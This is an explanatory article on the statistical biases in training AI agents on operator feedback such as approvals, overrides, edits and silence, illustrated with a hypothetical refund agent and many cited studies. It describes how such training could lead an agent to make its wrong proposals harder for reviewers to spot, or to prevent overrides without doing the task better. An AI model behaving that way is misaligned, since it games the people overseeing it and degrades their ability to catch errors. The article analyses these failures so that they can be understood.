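# Biases in training AI agents on operator overrides, approvals and other implicit feedback

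## Operator feedback as training data

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as editing files, answering customers or issuing payments. Most agents work under the supervision of a person, the *operator*, who can approve an action, stop it, repair the result, complain about it or do nothing. In a coding tool, the operator is the user. The software around the agent records much of this behaviour, and developers increasingly train agents on the records. They are a form of *implicit feedback*, which people give in the course of their work, unlike ratings they give on request.

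Companies now train models on operator feedback from ordinary products. GitHub announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train models on interaction data from the free and individual paid plans of its coding assistant Copilot, unless users opted out. Its list of such data begins with "Outputs accepted or modified by you".

An operator's reaction to an agent's action depends partly on whether the action was right, but also on whether the operator was paying attention, what they knew and how the screen was laid out. An agent trained on operator reactions learns from all of these factors.

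### From a proposal to a number

An agent chooses its actions using a rule called the *policy*. In practice the policy is a neural network, and Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the word for the model being trained. A *reward* is a number that developers assign to an action afterwards. Training adjusts the network so that actions with high rewards become more likely in similar situations. Since people react to only some of an agent's actions, developers often train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict the reward from the situation and the action. It can then score proposed actions that nobody has looked at.

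The discussion below uses one example throughout, with invented numbers. An online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests, and clerks supervise the agent. For each request, the agent reads the customer's message, the order record and the shop's rules, then proposes to refund in full, refund in part, refuse or ask for more evidence. The proposal appears in a queue on a clerk's screen. The clerk can approve it with one click, change the amount or replace it with another decision. If no clerk acts on it within two hours, the shop's software carries it out.

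Suppose a customer writes that a 40-dollar kettle arrived with a cracked lid and attaches a photograph. At 10:14 the agent proposes a full refund, and at 10:15 a clerk clicks "approve". The log records the request, the order, the action, the reaction and both times, but not whether the clerk opened the photograph. Overnight, a script assigns a reward of 1 if a clerk approved the proposal or two hours passed without a response, and 0 if a clerk changed the amount or overrode the proposal. This proposal gets a 1, so training makes the agent slightly more likely to propose a full refund for similar messages.

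Real systems make the same conversion. The open-source project behind RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* modified a coding assistant to report `accepted=True` when the user presses Tab to take a suggestion, and `accepted=False` when ten seconds pass without a Tab or the user types something else. It uses those labels directly as rewards. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead trained a reward model in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They labelled each of a million responses from Meta's chatbot 1 if the user had put a heart on it and 0 otherwise, then trained the model to predict the label from the conversation.

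In symbols, let $x$ stand for everything the log holds about a request, $a$ for an action, $\pi(a \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy gives to that action, and $R$ for the reward. Training looks for the policy with the highest average reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\;\mathbb{E}[R \mid x, a]\Big]$$

A reward model estimates the inner term, $\mathbb{E}[R \mid x, a]$. The formula has no term for correctness, which affects the expected reward only to the extent that the reactions that determine $R$ depend on it.

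### What each reaction leaves unrecorded

An **approval** records a click, whether or not the operator read what they were approving. Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it submits, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), so approvals can reflect very different amounts of attention.

An **override** records that the operator stopped, replaced or reversed the action, but not why. A clerk may have caught a mistake, or may know from a phone call that the customer has already received a replacement, which no agent could have worked out from the order record. Sometimes the operator writes down a reason, but converting the feedback into a reward discards it. The Decoder, reporting on a training system called OpenClaw-RL, gives the example "You should have checked the file first". A reward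 of 0 records the disapproval but not that the agent should have checked the file.

An **edit** gives more information, because it contains an alternative. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes two ways to use it: train the model to produce the edited version, or give the agent a penalty that grows with the amount of editing. Either way, the operator's final version becomes the standard. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), who tested their system *Echo* on code completion at Tencent, call the code that eventually settles in the editor "irrefutable ground truth". They argue that professional users are responsible for the outcome and therefore keep correcting a flawed proposal until it is right. This is plausible for code that has to run, but much less so for a clerk who changes 40 dollars to 35 and never looks at the reason code underneath. An edit doesn't show which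 of the untouched parts the operator checked, or whether the changed part was wrong or just not to their taste.

When an operator and agent converse, the operator usually objects through a **dissatisfied follow-up**. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) use four categories: the user rephrases the request, points out an error, points out an error and explains how to fix it, or asks for something that was missing. These messages come without labels, so at scale another language model has to interpret them. In conversations annotated turn by turn for the paper, GPT-4o-mini, now an old and small model, found only 36% of the turns that contained feedback.

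In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) used a different model as judge to annotate 535,737 rounds of conversation between senior engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding the opening task descriptions, the judge labelled 76.6% of the replies neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. The Qwen Team explains that satisfied users move on to the next requirement without giving praise. But the judge was also instructed to choose "neutral" when in doubt, so the neutral replies probably include some mild displeasure. In SALT-NLP's *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of coding sessions from public repositories, 45.7% of the analysed user turns with Claude Code contain a correction, a rejection or a report of failure. The two studies cover different users and tools, and the measured rate of objections also depends partly on how each study defines an objection.

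**Silence**, the absence of any recorded reaction, is common. Nadi (2026), in *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, examined 7,581 pull requests (packages of proposed code changes) that Copilot had written and found no human intervention in 58% of them. Silence can mean that the operator was content, was busy, or never opened the page. Developers must still assign it a value in training, and they choose quite different ones. RLinf's ten-second rule treats silence as a rejection, which pushes the agent away from the action, while the refund shop treats it as consent, which pushes the agent towards it. The Qwen Team keep neutral replies, the nearest thing to silence in a conversation, out of the part of training that separates good behaviour from bad, and use them only as text to imitate.

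### Why developers want it

Paying people to rate model outputs is expensive. Lambert says even a small contract with a company that supplies human comparisons of outputs costs about $500,000 and delivers over six weeks, and the buyer should expect to throw out a good part of the early batches. Asking users instead interrupts them, as Liu and colleagues note, and few reply. Because ratings are scarce, *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) looks for a substitute in mouse movements and webcam-tracked gaze. Adding these signals raised the reward model's accuracy in predicting preferences from 55% to 64%.

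Reactions in the course of work, on the other hand, come in without anyone asking for them. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that the code-suggestion model Cursor trains on accepted and rejected suggestions handles over 400 million requests a day. The reactions also come from real people doing real tasks, which matters because a developer who builds a practice environment for an agent can imitate the computer far more easily than the person using it. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) concludes that deployed systems that ignore the feedback they already receive "leave performance on the table indefinitely".

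The closest real counterparts to the refund clerks are 40 customer-support workers at Airbnb. In *Agent-in-the-Loop*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had them mark, on more than 5,000 live cases, which of two drafted replies they preferred and whether they used it. The workers still had to fill in a form, so this is halfway between implicit feedback and ratings on request, but they handled about 11 such cases a day without falling behind their colleagues. Each update of the models took weeks, down from three months under the earlier procedure, which relied on separate annotation after the fact. The two marks carried different information. Training on strongly preferred replies made the model's answers more helpful but lowered its citation accuracy score from 0.123 to 0.109. Keeping only the preferred replies that workers had also used raised the score to 0.137 but lost part of the gain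 in helpfulness.

Training on operator feedback could make agents better liked without making them better. Dong and colleagues report that users accepted 35.7% of suggestions after training, up from 25.7%, but acceptance is itself an operator reaction, so it doesn't show whether the agents improved. The Qwen Team's result is stronger evidence because it comes from SWE-bench Verified, which uses software tests to check whether a repair works. They trained one model to favour behaviour that had drawn positive replies and avoid behaviour that had drawn negative ones, and another only to imitate the same conversations. The first succeeded on 59.8% of tasks and the second on 54.2%. Operators' reactions therefore carry information about correctness, at least when the operators are senior engineers judging code.

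### Correct and unopposed

An action is *correct* if it is right by the standard that the operator would apply with full information and enough time. It is *unopposed* if nobody objected. Developers want the first and their logs contain the second. Suppose the refund agent makes 1,000 proposals, and the shop afterwards investigates every one of them thoroughly, which no real shop would do:

| | No objection | Objection | Total |
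|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Wrong | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

The agent is right 80% of the time and unopposed 88% of the time. The clerks aren't useless: they let 95% of the correct proposals through and only 60% of the wrong ones. The two rates are connected by

$$P(\text{unopposed}) = P(\text{correct})\,P(\text{unopposed} \mid \text{correct}) + P(\text{wrong})\,P(\text{unopposed} \mid \text{wrong})$$

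which here gives 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.88. Under the shop's scoring rule, this is also the average reward.

Suppose training raises the average reward to 0.94. If the clerks react as before, the agent must now be correct in about 97% of cases, up from 80%. But the average would also reach 0.94 if the agent stayed at 80% and its wrong proposals became harder to spot, so that clerks let through 90% of them instead of 60%. The shop can't tell from the log which of these happened. It would need the investigation, which it doesn't carry out.

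Han and colleagues used a reward model to predict which of a Meta chatbot's responses users would put a heart on. They found that it sometimes gave low scores to *valid* refusals, because people seldom put a heart on a refusal, even a proper one. They tried to filter such cases out of the training data, with marginal success, and then relied on a separate safety reward to counteract them. The reward model predicted reactions very well, and across ten versions of the chatbot its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from live users. This accuracy doesn't prevent the problem, because even a perfect predictor of hearts would give low scores to proper refusals.

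The Qwen Team tried to record what the user expressed separately from whether the complaint was fair. Their judge labels each in its own field, so an assistant that followed its instructions and got scolded anyway receives "negative" and "unreasonable". This is the right distinction, but the judge has access only to the conversation, not to what else the user knew. The paper's training formulas also use only the first field.

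### Selection, position and confounding

*Selection bias* is distortion caused by systematic differences between the cases with recorded feedback and the rest. If the clerks open only requests above 200 dollars, every override concerns an expensive item, and each kettle refund gets a 1 by timeout, whether or not it was correct.

*Position bias* arises because where and when an option appears affects how people react to it. If the screen lists a full refund first and store credit second, clerks in a hurry will choose the refund more often than its merits justify, and the agent will learn that full refunds are popular. Zhao and colleagues guarded against this at Airbnb by showing the two drafts in random order. Few developers know how large these effects are in their own product, and Lambert calls designing feedback interfaces more of an art than a science.

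*Confounding* is distortion caused by a factor that influences both the choice of action and the judgement of it. The refund agent might offer full refunds mainly to long-standing customers, for whom the clerks approve almost anything. Full refunds then earn high rewards partly because of who receives them, and the agent may start to offer them to new customers too. Liu and colleagues found a similar effect in conversations from a public site for comparing chatbots. Prompts that led to praise were on average of lower quality than randomly chosen ones. Many were attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it to continue.

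## What an approval says about correctness

Suppose for now that the refund clerks respond to every proposal, so that "no objection" always means a click on "approve". An operator's *true-approval rate*, $s$, is the probability that they approve a correct action, and their *false-approval rate*, $f$, is the probability that they approve a wrong one. For the clerks, $s$ is 95% and $f$ is 60%. An approval is like an all-clear from a medical test, which is less informative the more often sick people also get it.

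Let $p$ be the probability that a proposal is correct before anyone looks at it. Bayes' rule gives the probability after an approval:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

For the refund agent, this is 0.76 / 0.88, or 86%, up from 80%. For a rejection, $1-s$ and $1-f$ replace $s$ and $f$, and the probability drops to 0.04 / 0.12, or 33%.

If $A$ is the overall approval rate, $ps + (1-p)f$, the two shifts are

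$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{approved}) - p = \frac{p(1-p)(s-f)}{A}$$

$$p - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{rejected}) = \frac{p(1-p)(s-f)}{1-A}$$

Both formulas contain the gap $s-f$, so an operator who approves correct and wrong actions equally often provides no information. For example, an operator who approves everything has an $s$ of 1 but a gap of zero. The formulas differ only in the denominator, which makes the rarer reaction move the estimate further. Since the clerks approve 88% of proposals, a rejection moves it about seven times as far as an approval.

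### A planted dangerous command

Measuring $f$ requires knowing which actions were wrong. In a study of coding agents published in August 2026, Anthropic planted a wrong action. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one of the agent's requests for permission to run a command showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ran. The command was refused by 143 testers, or 13.6%, which puts $f$ at about 86%.

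To see what an approval from such a reviewer is worth, assume that 1% of an agent's commands are dangerous and that reviewers approve 98% of the safe ones. Both numbers are guesses. Out of 100,000 commands:

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 97,020 | 1,980 | 99,000 |
| Dangerous | 864 | 136 | 1,000 |
| Total | 97,884 | 2,116 | 100,000 |

An approval lowers the probability that a command is dangerous from 1% to 0.88%, while a rejection raises it to 6.4%. Nearly all the information about danger comes from the 2% of commands that people rejected, but 94% of those commands were safe. A script that turns every rejection into a reward of 0 would therefore mostly penalize safe commands.

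The guess of 98% has little effect on the result for approvals. Even if reviewers never refused a safe command, an approval would lower the chance of danger only to 0.87%. The guess matters much more for rejections, because if reviewers refused 10% of safe commands instead of 2%, a rejection would raise the chance of danger only to 1.4%. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the ordinary prompts in the same sessions, so we can estimate $f$ from the study but not $s$.

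The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% of those that came early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with *approval fatigue*, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Under the same assumptions as before, an approval after 50 prompts lowers the chance that a command is dangerous from 1% to 0.97%, and a rejection raises it only to 2.5%. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approvals as growing trust, since they may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving.

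With this many testers, chance could shift the 86% by only about two percentage points either way, so the study's design is a bigger concern. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose from a bad command, which probably made them more careless than usual, though knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. It also isn't quite clear who they were, since the article calls them professional testers, while the chart caption that the programmer Simon Willison quotes calls them developers. The decline over a session may partly reflect which testers were left. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor timed the swap, and people who got through 50 prompts beforehand may have been fast clickers from the start.

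Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the result would be the same whether 14% of people were always careful or everyone was careful 14% of the time. The difference matters for training because in the first case a developer could look for the careful people and learn from their approvals. Finally, Anthropic published the study to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check as the default, and a low catch rate helped its case. The catch rate may differ in other settings, but it would have to be much higher for approvals of single commands to be strong evidence.

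### Why 97% approval could mean almost anything

Anthropic grants that most of the permission prompts behind Claude Code's 97% approval rate are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks a rate this high suggests that many users click by reflex. It may be right, but the rate alone can't show it. The approval rate $A$ is one measured number that depends on three unknown ones, and very different combinations produce 97%:

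| Reviewer | $s$ | $f$ | Share of actions that are wrong | Wrong actions approved per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 98% | 5% | 1.1% | fewer than 1 |
| As inattentive as the testers | 98% | 86.4% | 8.6% | about 74 |
| Not reading at all | 97% | 97% | anything | up to 970 |

A good agent with a careful reviewer and a mediocre agent with a careless one leave the same record.

Still, an approval rate limits $s$ and $f$, because it is a weighted average of the two and must lie between them. If users approve good work at least as often as bad, $f$ can't exceed the approval rate. For permission prompts, this means only that $f$ is at most 97%. The limit is tighter for the plans that Claude Code submits before starting work. Users approve only 61% of these, so their $f$ for plans is at most 61%, compared with the testers' 86% for commands. Users therefore treat plans differently from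 the way the testers treated commands, but they aren't necessarily good judges of plans, because they may be turning down many good ones as a matter of taste.

Some recorded approvals involve no judgement. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 the user couldn't tell from the command in the prompt what would happen. For instance, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever is in the script. Under automatic approval $s$ and $f$ are both 1, and training on such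 approvals adds data with no information about correctness.

### Automation bias

Unlike fatigue, which builds up over many prompts, *automation bias* can affect even the first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them, and notes that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable.

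The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists' share of correct ratings fell from 80% when the suggestion was right to 20% when it was wrong, and very experienced radiologists' share fell from 82% to 46%. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build the radiologists' trust in the system.

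Training people about AI doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour AI course. Doctors given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained planted errors in half the cases scored 73.3%. Part of that difference is due to the loss of good advice, and the trial can't isolate that part because no group worked without advice.

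The most useful experiment for training on approvals is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which was larger and used a duller task. It had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly read from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures, with errors in some of them, and had registered their hypotheses in advance. A random half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while the others only had to mark it.

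People who had to supply a correction rejected fewer suggestions. They accepted more of the wrong ones, so $f$ rose, but they also accepted more of the correct ones, so $s$ rose too. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others. Overriding also takes more work than approving in the refund queue, since approving takes one click and overriding means working out another decision. If the shop added a compulsory "reason" box to every override, its approval rate would probably go up with no change in the agent, and any developer watching that rate would see what looked like an improvement.

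Beck and colleagues also found that a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect. Whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong made no difference either, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that early successes make people too trusting. Sceptics of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, but they also rejected more correct figures.

The kind of error mattered more than any of this. Participants caught 82% of mistyped or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules, so $f$ was 18%, about 23% and 69% respectively. Approvals from such reviewers would be much better at teaching an agent to copy numbers accurately than to apply the rules. A refund agent could likewise learn not to mistype amounts while continuing to misread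 the returns policy.

Not everyone who supervises an AI defers to it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't used experts on tasks that fitted their work, whereas five of the nine that did used online crowdworkers with no stake in the outcome. Refund clerks who answer for their decisions may well be less prone to this bias than hired testers.

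### When reviewers look closely

Two recent experiments measured both rates for people who approve or deny an agent's actions one by one. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which exceeded the user's request. In Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 80 volunteers judged requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens. The simplest was a conventional prompt briefly describing the next step. The most elaborate also showed the user's original restriction and the combined effect of the action and the steps before it.

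To compare the results, the last two columns below assume that 20% of actions are wrong before review, as for the refund agent.

| Condition | $s$ | $f$ | Wrong, if approved | Wrong, if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated day, approval of every action | 94.1% | 40.3% | 9.7% | 72% |
| Conventional prompt | 91.7% | 55.0% | 13.0% | 57% |
| Prompt with combined effect | 85.8% | 24.2% | 6.6% | 57% |

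The fuller screen halves the chance that an approved action is wrong. It doesn't make rejections more reliable, because people who see more also turn down more good requests. The overall approval rate fell from 73% to 55%, so a developer who judged screens by approval rate would choose the one that produces worse training data. The median review time also rose from 16 to 33 seconds. Most of the drop in unsafe approvals came from giving reviewers more facts, because a plain chronological log with the same facts lowered $f$ to 32.5%. Hossain and colleagues can't rule out that their way of arranging the facts added nothing.

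A clearer display doesn't always improve accuracy. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested one that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change.

Yan's 40.3% is an average over very different actions. When every action needed approval, 21% of participants let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling, and 88% let it call the airport to confirm a flight. Many of the 88% may have wanted the call. Approving it may not have been a mistake by the standard of what the operator would want with full information, so 40.3% probably overstates $f$ as defined here.

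Asking less often isn't a reliable fix either. Another group in the same experiment wrote standing rules in advance and saw an average of 11 prompts instead of 18. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions put to them. The comparison is imperfect because they saw only the actions their rules hadn't already settled, but it doesn't suggest that people automatically pay more attention when they see fewer prompts.

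A recent visible failure seems to make programmers pay more attention, though perhaps not for long. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect that passed the available checks. The programmers handed in 43 of 71 such tasks with the defect still there, and rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of those 43. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. These numbers are small, and whether a visible failure came earlier or later in the session made no difference overall. Time spent was a better guide than confidence to whether programmers had fixed the defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on average on the tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 on those where they missed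 it.

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports, based on usage data, that experienced users approve fewer steps individually but interrupt more often when something seems unusual. They may be saving their attention for moments that look odd, which works only for errors that look unusual.

Reviewers also miss more mistakes when mistakes are rare. In most of these experiments a large share of the actions were wrong, which gave people a reason to keep looking. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed data from students who sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When only one cell in ten was cancerous, and the students knew it, they missed 51% of the cancerous ones. Taking a majority vote made this worse, because when each person is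 wrong more than half the time, the majority is wrong even more often. If operators behave the same way, $f$ will rise as an agent improves and its mistakes become rare, even if the remaining mistakes are no harder to spot. Asking a second clerk to approve each refund wouldn't necessarily help.

In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, 290 annotators labelled images of cells, 20% of which were cancerous. Mixed in were practice images on which the annotators received feedback. When half of the practice images were cancerous instead of a fifth, annotators missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. When only a fifth were cancerous, the misses carried over into training. In the version of that condition with yes-or-no answers, the pooled labels missed 28% of the cancerous cells, and neural networks trained on those labels missed 24%. A shop could do something similar to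 the practice images by adding known mistakes to the clerks' queue, which would also let it measure $f$.

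## What an override says about the agent's action

When a clerk overrides the refund agent, the shop learns more than it would from a click on "reject", because the clerk also supplies another decision. Suppose the agent proposes a full refund for the kettle and the clerk changes it to 15 dollars. The *timing* of the override shows that the clerk thought something had gone wrong by then, and the *correction* shows what the clerk wanted instead. Either judgment can be wrong even when the other is right.

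*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes training clinical software by treating every override as a labelled preference, meaning that the doctor prefers one action to another for this patient. It cites a review in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. Most people would instead see such rates as a sign of bad software. Treating an override as a preference may be fair when a doctor has weighed up the recommendation, but doctors who dismiss 96% of alerts have probably stopped reading them.

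Of the 120 objections in the shop's imagined investigation, 80 were to wrong proposals and 40 to correct ones. If all 120 were overrides, each request had only one right decision, and the clerks found it for 56 of the 80 wrong proposals, then the clerks were right to override in 67% of cases but chose the right replacement in only 47%. An agent that learned to avoid what the clerks overrode would therefore learn the right lesson more often than one that copied their replacements. Robotics researchers have built training methods on both approaches.

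### Copying the correction

In robotics, an override is usually a takeover, in which a person watching the robot takes the controls, steers for a while and hands them back. The simplest way to learn from this is to copy the person. *Behavioural cloning* does so by training a policy on recordings of an expert doing the whole task. But small errors carry the robot into situations the expert never got into, where it has no examples to follow, and the errors grow. DAgger fixes this by letting the learner act part of the time and recording what the expert would do in the situations that result. However, it switches control between them at random, and people steer a car badly when it responds to them only some of the time.

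In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the learner drives until a human expert thinks the car is in an unsafe position. The expert then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. Only the expert's actions during takeovers become new training examples. The task was to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. All the learners compared started from 10,000 recorded expert actions and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, the HG-DAgger learner improved faster and more steadily than the others, as measured by how often it left the road or hit a car.

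This works if the expert's actions are worth copying and the learner can see what prompted them. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the expert has information the learner lacks. That hardly mattered in their driving task, where the learner received its distance from the road's edges and from the nearest cars. It matters a great deal when a clerk refuses a refund because of a phone call the agent doesn't know about. The agent sees only a request to refund an ordinary cracked kettle, labeled "refuse", and learns to refuse similar requests. Kelly and colleagues also warn against using the method where the expert can't quickly spot and react to danger, and the reviewers in the previous section often couldn't do this.

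### Learning from the timing

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) observe in *RLIF* that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. Their example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment instead of avoiding the situation. RLIF therefore gives the step just before a takeover a reward of −1 and every other step 0, regardless of how good the correction was. It then uses reinforcement learning to look for the policy with the highest total reward.

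The penalty falls on the last step, although the mistake may have come much earlier. Reinforcement learning deals with this by estimating the long-run value of each action, which includes the rewards that follow it:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action, $r$ the immediate reward, and $s'$ and $a'$ the next situation and action. The discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the refund agent works in four steps: it opens an order, reads the item line, checks the rules and proposes an amount. Clerks override the final amount 60% of the time if the agent opened the wrong order, and 5% of the time if it opened the right one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, opening the wrong order has a value of −0.9³ × 0.60, or −0.44, and opening the right one −0.04. The agent learns to open the right order, even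 though no clerk objected to that step. The shop's overnight script scores only the final proposal, so it would attribute every override to the amount. But estimating the values of the first step takes many cases with the right order and many with the wrong one, because you can't tell from a single override which step was at fault.

Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the resulting policy can be than the best possible one. Let $V$ be a policy's expected total reward on the real task, with $V^{\star}$ for the best policy, $V^{\text{exp}}$ for the expert's own behaviour and $V^{\text{ref}}$ for the standard by which the expert judges the agent. Then

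$$V^{\star} - V^{\text{RLIF}} \;\le\; \min\{V^{\star} - V^{\text{ref}},\; V^{\star} - V^{\text{exp}}\} + \frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The agent loses at most as much as the better of the expert's behaviour and the expert's standard, plus some slack. The slack grows with $\delta$, how far an action must fall short before the expert reacts, and with $\epsilon$, how often the agent acts differently from the expert or the standard. The corresponding limit for DAgger includes the expert's behaviour but not the expert's standard. RLIF can therefore outperform an expert who recognises good driving but drives badly.

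The slack can be large. If each step earns at most 1 point and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the highest possible total is 100. If the expert tolerates actions that lose up to 1 point and the agent differs from the expert half the time, the slack is 1 × 0.5 / 0.01, or 50 points. An agent could keep making small mistakes without any of them being bad enough to trigger a takeover.

The proof also depends on an assumption about the expert:

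$$P(\text{takeover} \mid s) = \begin{cases}\beta & \text{if } Q^{\text{ref}}(s, a^{\text{exp}}) > Q^{\text{ref}}(s, a) + \delta\\ 1-\beta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

with $\beta$ above one half. Takeovers must be more likely when the agent's action is clearly worse than the expert's, $a^{\text{exp}}$. A policy that avoids takeovers as far as possible must then choose actions that are nearly as good as the expert's. For such a policy to exist, the expert's own behaviour must not draw takeovers. This fails if one clerk always replaces refunds with store credit and another always does the opposite. No policy can satisfy both, so the agent will favour whichever clerk is on duty more often. If takeovers depend on something other than the quality of actions, RLIF still looks for the policy with the fewest takeovers, but the bound no longer applies, and an agent may learn to prevent overrides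 without doing the task any better.

Luo and colleagues tested the assumption by comparing simulated experts who followed this rule with experts who took over at random. In one task, a simulated robot hand had to turn a pen to a target position. The scores are success rates in percent:

| Expert's level, relative to the best expert | RLIF, takeovers after poor actions | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
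|---|---|---|---|
| About 90% | 88.5 | 42.9 | 73.5 |
| About 40% | 80.9 | 34.1 | 60.0 |
| About 10% | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 77.8 | 35.1 | 54.0 |

With the weakest expert, an RLIF agent that learned from well-timed takeovers did more than twice as well as one that copied the corrections. With random takeovers, RLIF did worse than plain behavioural cloning, which scored 54.1 without any takeovers. On a simulated walking task with a weak expert, the score also fell from 102.9 to 66.8 and then to 33.6 as Luo and colleagues made the expert's judgement less accurate.

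These experiments show that RLIF works when takeovers follow the rule, but they don't show that people follow it. Luo and colleagues also had a human operator supervise a real robot arm. After about 20 minutes of training, the arm fit a peg into a tight hole in all 20 trials. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the operator decided when to step in.

### When people step in

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied this directly in *Q-OIL*. Eight people, all familiar with remote control of robots, supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 time steps. The researchers trained a strong policy for each task and used its value estimates to grade the actions.

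By this measure, the robot's actions at the moment of a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times. Takeovers differed from other moments in that the estimated value had levelled off or fallen beforehand. People stepped in when the robot stopped making progress, whereas under RLIF's rule, they would react to a single poor action.

A model based on stalled progress predicted 61% of the takeovers in the test data, and 17.5% of its predicted takeovers were real. A model based on single poor actions scored 45% and 11.4%, and random guessing scored 8.4% on both measures. Stalled progress is therefore the better predictor, but single poor actions also help predict takeovers, and neither model explains most of the timing. The participants reportedly intervened when they judged the robot to be failing or making too little progress. If they were instructed to do so, the instructions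 partly explain the finding.

When an agent stalls, it is harder to tell which action led to the override. RLIF penalizes the step where the operator intervenes, which may be no worse than the twenty before it, so the value estimate has to propagate the penalty back to the step where the problem began. Useful work can also look like a stall. A coding agent may read files for ten minutes before changing anything, with no visible progress. If the user loses patience and interrupts, training on that interruption teaches the agent to read less.

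Effort also affects when people step in. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision as a comparison between what the person would do and what they expect the robot to do:

$$P(\text{takeover} \mid s, a^{h}) = \Phi\big(Q(s,a^{h}) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi}[Q(s,a)] - c\big)$$

Here $a^{h}$ is the person's preferred action, $\hat\pi$ is their expectation of the robot's behaviour and $c$ is the effort of taking over. The cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$ turns the net benefit into a probability, which is one half when the net benefit is zero. A person is more likely to step in when the robot is heading for a glass jar than for a plastic one, because more is at stake.

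Suppose the person's action would be better than the robot's by 1 unit. If $c$, the trouble of taking over, is 0, the person takes over with a probability of 84%. If $c$ is 2, the probability is 16%, although the robot's mistake is the same. Beck and colleagues similarly found that people rejected fewer AI-suggested figures when they had to supply the right one. Overrides therefore show which mistakes people found worth the trouble of correcting, and a developer who redesigns the controls can change which mistakes those are.

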